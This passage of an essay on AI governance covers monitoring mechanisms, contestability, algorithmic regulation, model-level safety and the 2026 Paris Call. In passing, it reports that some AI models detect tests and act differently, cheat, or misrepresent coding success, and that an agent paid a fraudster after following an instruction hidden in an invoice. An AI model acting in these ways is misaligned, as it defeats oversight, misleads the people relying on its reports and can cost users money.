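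Mechanisms can also expose people they were never meant to cover. Reuel and colleagues warn of this risk with hardware that monitors AI projects. For example, a meter that counts each cloud customer's chip-hours might reveal that a newspaper has suddenly begun to process a very large set of documents. The cloud company could limit this exposure by keeping the counts to itself, reporting only customers above a legal threshold, and deleting the other customers' counts.

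Splitting control, as Clipper did, helps only if the holders are independent. If each of two agencies has a 5% chance of abusing its access in a given year, the chance that both do so is 0.25% if they act independently. If both take orders from the same minister, that chance is closer to 5%. Rival governments could each hold a share of control over an international mechanism, though any of them might then be able to block its use.

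### Rules that nobody can break

Some legal scholars object to certain mechanisms even when a trustworthy body controls them. Roger Brownsword calls the use of design in place of rules "technological management". For example, a car that won't start until the seat belt is fastened removes the choice drivers have under a seat belt law to disobey and risk a fine.

Brownsword (2006) argues in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* that people can choose to do right only if they could also do wrong, and links this choice to human dignity. Brownsword concedes that it is unclear why the choice should matter more than people's physical safety. Lucy (2024) argues in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* that the cumulative effect of a general move from law to technological management would be to reduce human agency in the world.

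People who think a law is unjust can break it openly and make a court consider their reasons. If nobody can break a rule, no such case reaches a court, and a bad rule may last longer.

The objection is strongest against mechanisms that act on ordinary people. It is weaker when a mechanism stops a cloud company from renting 30,000 chips to an unidentified customer, because the company loses no important chance to develop its moral character. Many AI mechanisms also leave people a choice. A location check reports a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it, and people can remove most watermarks.

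Brownsword has since considered when technological management would be legitimate. *Law, technology, and society* (Brownsword, 2020) proposes a "triple licence", under which a measure must protect the basic conditions everyone needs to live and act, fit the community's fundamental values, and be acceptable to the public. Chip monitoring might well meet the first requirement but not the last.

An earlier article, *Technological management and the rule of law* (Brownsword, 2016), examines whether legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles can apply where technology has replaced rules. Fuller held, among other things, that laws should be public, clear and stable, and that officials should enforce them as written. Much of this also applies to a technical mechanism. Its operator can publish how it works, announce changes before they take effect, and test whether it blocks what the law forbids and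 nothing else.

### The right to contest a decision

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, considers the main loss to be people's ability to argue back. Her *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020) distinguishes "legal by design", which automates compliance, from "legal protection by design", which builds legal safeguards into a system, including people's ability to contest its decisions. An interviewee in Mare's *resistance is futile* points out that a driver can contest a speeding ticket in court but has nothing to contest there if technology prevents speeding.

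Laurence Diver's *Digisprudence* (2021) sets requirements for people who design software. Code should show who made it and for what purpose, leave users some choice, and let them contest what it does. Diver also values delay, because people can't object in time to a decision that takes effect immediately. For example, if a bank held an AI agent's payment for an hour, the company using the agent would have time to object.

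A formal right to contest a decision may be of little use in practice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The defendant could appeal, but he could not examine the calculation of his score for errors because the method was a trade secret. The court still allowed judges to use such scores, provided that they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let a score determine the sentence.

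*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six governance arrangements on whether the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. Algorithmic sentencing gets the second-lowest of four grades. Rost thinks disclosure and proper rights to contest a score would fix most of the problem, because the scoring tool, COMPAS, is a simple statistical model. Disclosure would help less with the most advanced AI models, which can detect tests and behave differently during them. The grades are one person's judgements, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to check.

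### When the regulator is an algorithm

Karen Yeung's *Algorithmic Regulation* (2018) breaks automated regulation into three parts, which makes it easier to see where a particular system goes wrong. A system's standard may be fixed or may adapt as data comes in. The system may detect past violations or predict future ones, and it may act automatically or advise a person. Together, these choices give eight kinds of system.

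A speed camera that issues fines automatically applies a fixed standard to violations that have already happened. A cloud company's software could also act automatically, but learn what normal use looks like and freeze the accounts of customers it predicts are preparing an illegal training run. A customer whose account is frozen might have broken no rule, could not have known where the limit was, and would have no official to ask for reasons.

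The company could remove much of the harm without changing how the software makes predictions, by sending each prediction to an employee who can phone the customer. This works only if the employee has the time and authority to disagree with the prediction.

### How far safeguards answer the objections

Appeals are the most obvious remedy for wrongful blocks, but they need staff. If a mechanism covers a million customers and wrongly blocks 1% of them each month, it could produce up to 10,000 justified appeals a month. Reviewing 10,000 appeals at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 31 people. The law should also settle whether a block stays in force during the appeal, since a company that loses its computers for six weeks may go out of business before it wins.

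A published specification lets outsiders find mistakes early. Blaze found Clipper's flaw only because the NSA had lent out a card and agreed to let him publish the results. A good design should remain secure when everything except the keys is public. Regulators can still keep some details secret, such as inspection dates.

Legislators can give a mechanism an expiry date, after which it lapses unless they renew it. This suits AI well because limits based on training compute or chip performance go out of date quickly. It is harder to apply to hardware, because a mechanism built into a chip can keep working after the law expires. A chip with a compulsory location check should therefore come with a way for its owner to switch the check off if the law is not renewed.

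The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how such safeguards can work together. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls, and Rost gives it the top grade for accountability. It also addresses the power to change a mechanism by letting manufacturers agree in advance how a device may change after approval. But most of these devices do one narrow job that a reviewer can assess, and none used generative AI.

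Defenders of technical mechanisms also point out that human enforcement is arbitrary. American export officials can visit only a few foreign customers, and a customer may never learn why it was chosen or skipped. A server can apply the same test to every registered chip. This consistency is an advantage, but it also means that a mistake in the test affects every chip, rather than one case at a time as a careless official's mistake would. The comparison therefore supports using software to find cases, with people available to correct it, more than leaving the whole decision to software.

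### Techno-solutionism

In *Techno-legal Solutionism* (2024), María Angel and danah boyd extend the charge of techno-solutionism, or treating a social problem as purely technical, to American legislators seeking to protect children online. The legislators' proposals would require platforms to design their products to prevent harms such as anxiety and bullying. Angel and boyd argue that these harms have many causes outside the platforms, and that the proposals rely on technology companies to fix them.

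A useful test is to ask how much of the problem would remain if the mechanism worked perfectly. With perfect location checks, officials would know where every exported chip was, but somebody would still have to investigate the missing ones. CSIS recommends more investigators at the US export-control agency, staff posted in hubs such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and agreements to share data with foreign customs authorities.

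Cost helps explain why governments are tempted to skip this part. CSIS estimates that servers for location checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above IAPS's estimate but still cheap for a government. Institutions cost more, and the companies they oversee have far more to spend. According to Chatham House, the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

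Reuel and colleagues, who work on the technology, warn that solving all the problems in their catalogue "will not have solved AI governance". Some solutions would conflict, and others could be misused. They still expect progress to make governance more robust overall. This is reasonable, since an understaffed regulator is better off with good measurements than without them. The risk is that a legislature funds the measurements and assumes it needs to do nothing more.

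### Whether safety is a property of the model

The same dispute arises over controls built into AI models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model usually lacks the context that determines whether its answer will do harm. A fraudster and a bank's marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email from a bank, and the fraudster can add the fraudulent link afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be elsewhere, for example in the software that scans emails and blocks malicious sites.

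According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, many such criticisms of model-level controls are compelling. The essay uses Hurricane Katrina to show how focusing on one component can mislead. After a levee broke and nearly 1,400 people died, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But neglected public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a developer can make its model less hazardous without reducing the harm people suffer.

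The essay also questions whether developers should manage the risks alone. They know their models well but may know little about hospitals or schools, and they tend to prefer measures that fit their existing routines. The Knight First Amendment Institute recommends bringing in outside experts and requiring organisations that use AI to assess their specific uses of it.

Supporters of model-level controls answer that a single change by the developer reaches every later user, including thousands of small businesses that have no safety staff. Some outputs, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, are harmful in almost any context, and no email filter can contain the damage once they are out. Removing such knowledge from the training data has had some success in small models. Developers of open-weight models can enforce only the choices they make before release.

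The tendencies of AI systems themselves matter more now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, because an AI agent can do harm that its user never intended. The models that Gray Swan tested cheated at very different rates, which is hard to explain unless some of the difference lies in the models. But context matters too, since the coding agents that Zhang studied misrepresented their success far more often in one collection of sessions than in another.

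"Safety" therefore covers at least two questions. The first is how often a model cheats or ignores instructions, which depends partly on the model and which its developer can measure and reduce. The second is whether an honest answer helps a criminal, which depends on who asked and what they do next. Controls on the model are most worthwhile for the first question and for rare, very dangerous knowledge. Fraud and other everyday misuse need defences on the victims' side.

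### Decisions that engineers cannot make

Some policy goals require choosing between different people's interests, and technical work can clarify that choice but not make it. Sharing AI's benefits is one example. Many poorer countries want access to computing power. Suppose governments agree to give them 1% of a data centre with 100,000 chips, which is 336,000 chip-hours every two weeks. Engineers can measure whether the centre delivered those hours and restrict their use to approved users.

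They cannot show that 1% is fair, or how to divide it. If two countries with 10 million and 90 million people share the hours equally, each gets 168,000, but if they share by population, the smaller gets 33,600 and the larger 302,400. The two divisions are equally easy to enforce. Technical work can also reveal that the offer is worth less than it seems, for instance if a country's internet connections are too slow to use its share.

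Technical evidence can also inform the decision about who bears a loss, but it can't settle it. Suppose an agent pays a fraudster €12,400 because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. Good logs can show that the model followed the instruction, that the company had switched off the check on new suppliers, and that the bank released the payment within a minute. Tests can estimate how often a better model or a longer delay would have prevented the loss. But the developer, the company and the bank all contributed, and a legislature or court has to decide how much each should pay. It may put the cost on whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply, or on whoever can best afford it.

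An international agreement also needs members. Technical work can show how much of the world's advanced computing power a proposed group controls, and so how much the agreement would leave out. Better verification can make joining less risky. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. If somebody could build a trusted device that reported only whether a training run complied, it would weaken that objection.

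According to Chatham House, the United States is reluctant to let other countries constrain its companies because it can regulate them at home and so gains little from outside constraints. A technical mechanism would not change that, nor can it decide whether countries without advanced AI should have a vote. Reuel and colleagues cite the inclusion of affected countries as an example of a problem that may need mainly non-technical solutions. Chatham House expects that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes politically worse than coordinating.

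### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security (Élysée, 2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and noted that the declaration was open to others. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

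Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

Most of the promises need little new technology:

| Promise | What already exists | What the signatories left open |
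|---|---|---|
| Developers can shut down models that they run | Companies control their own servers | Who may order a shutdown, and at what level of danger |
| Independent experts evaluate models | Several companies already admit outside testers | Whether a company may refuse, since the duty applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Governments and companies share warnings of serious incidents | Cybersecurity agencies run similar alert systems | Which incidents count, and whether a joint mechanism "would help" |
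| Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Courts and liability law | Who pays, especially when harm crosses a border |

Some of the technology is still missing. The signatories acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. Tests for loss of control are also immature. But even with better tests, the signatories would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and they could have agreed on a provisional limit with the tests they had.

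A week later the United States did sign an international declaration on AI, with nine other countries. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the declaration's aim as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both texts. One pair of declarations is weak evidence, but it fits Chatham House's account, in which the United States cooperates to protect its technological lead and avoids commitments that might constrain its own companies.

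The absence of the United States limits what the other governments can do with the shutdown promise. France could pass a law that lets an official order Mistral, a French company, to stop running a dangerous model. European regulators could keep an American model off their own market. But none of the nine governments could make OpenAI or Anthropic shut down a model running in a data centre in Texas.
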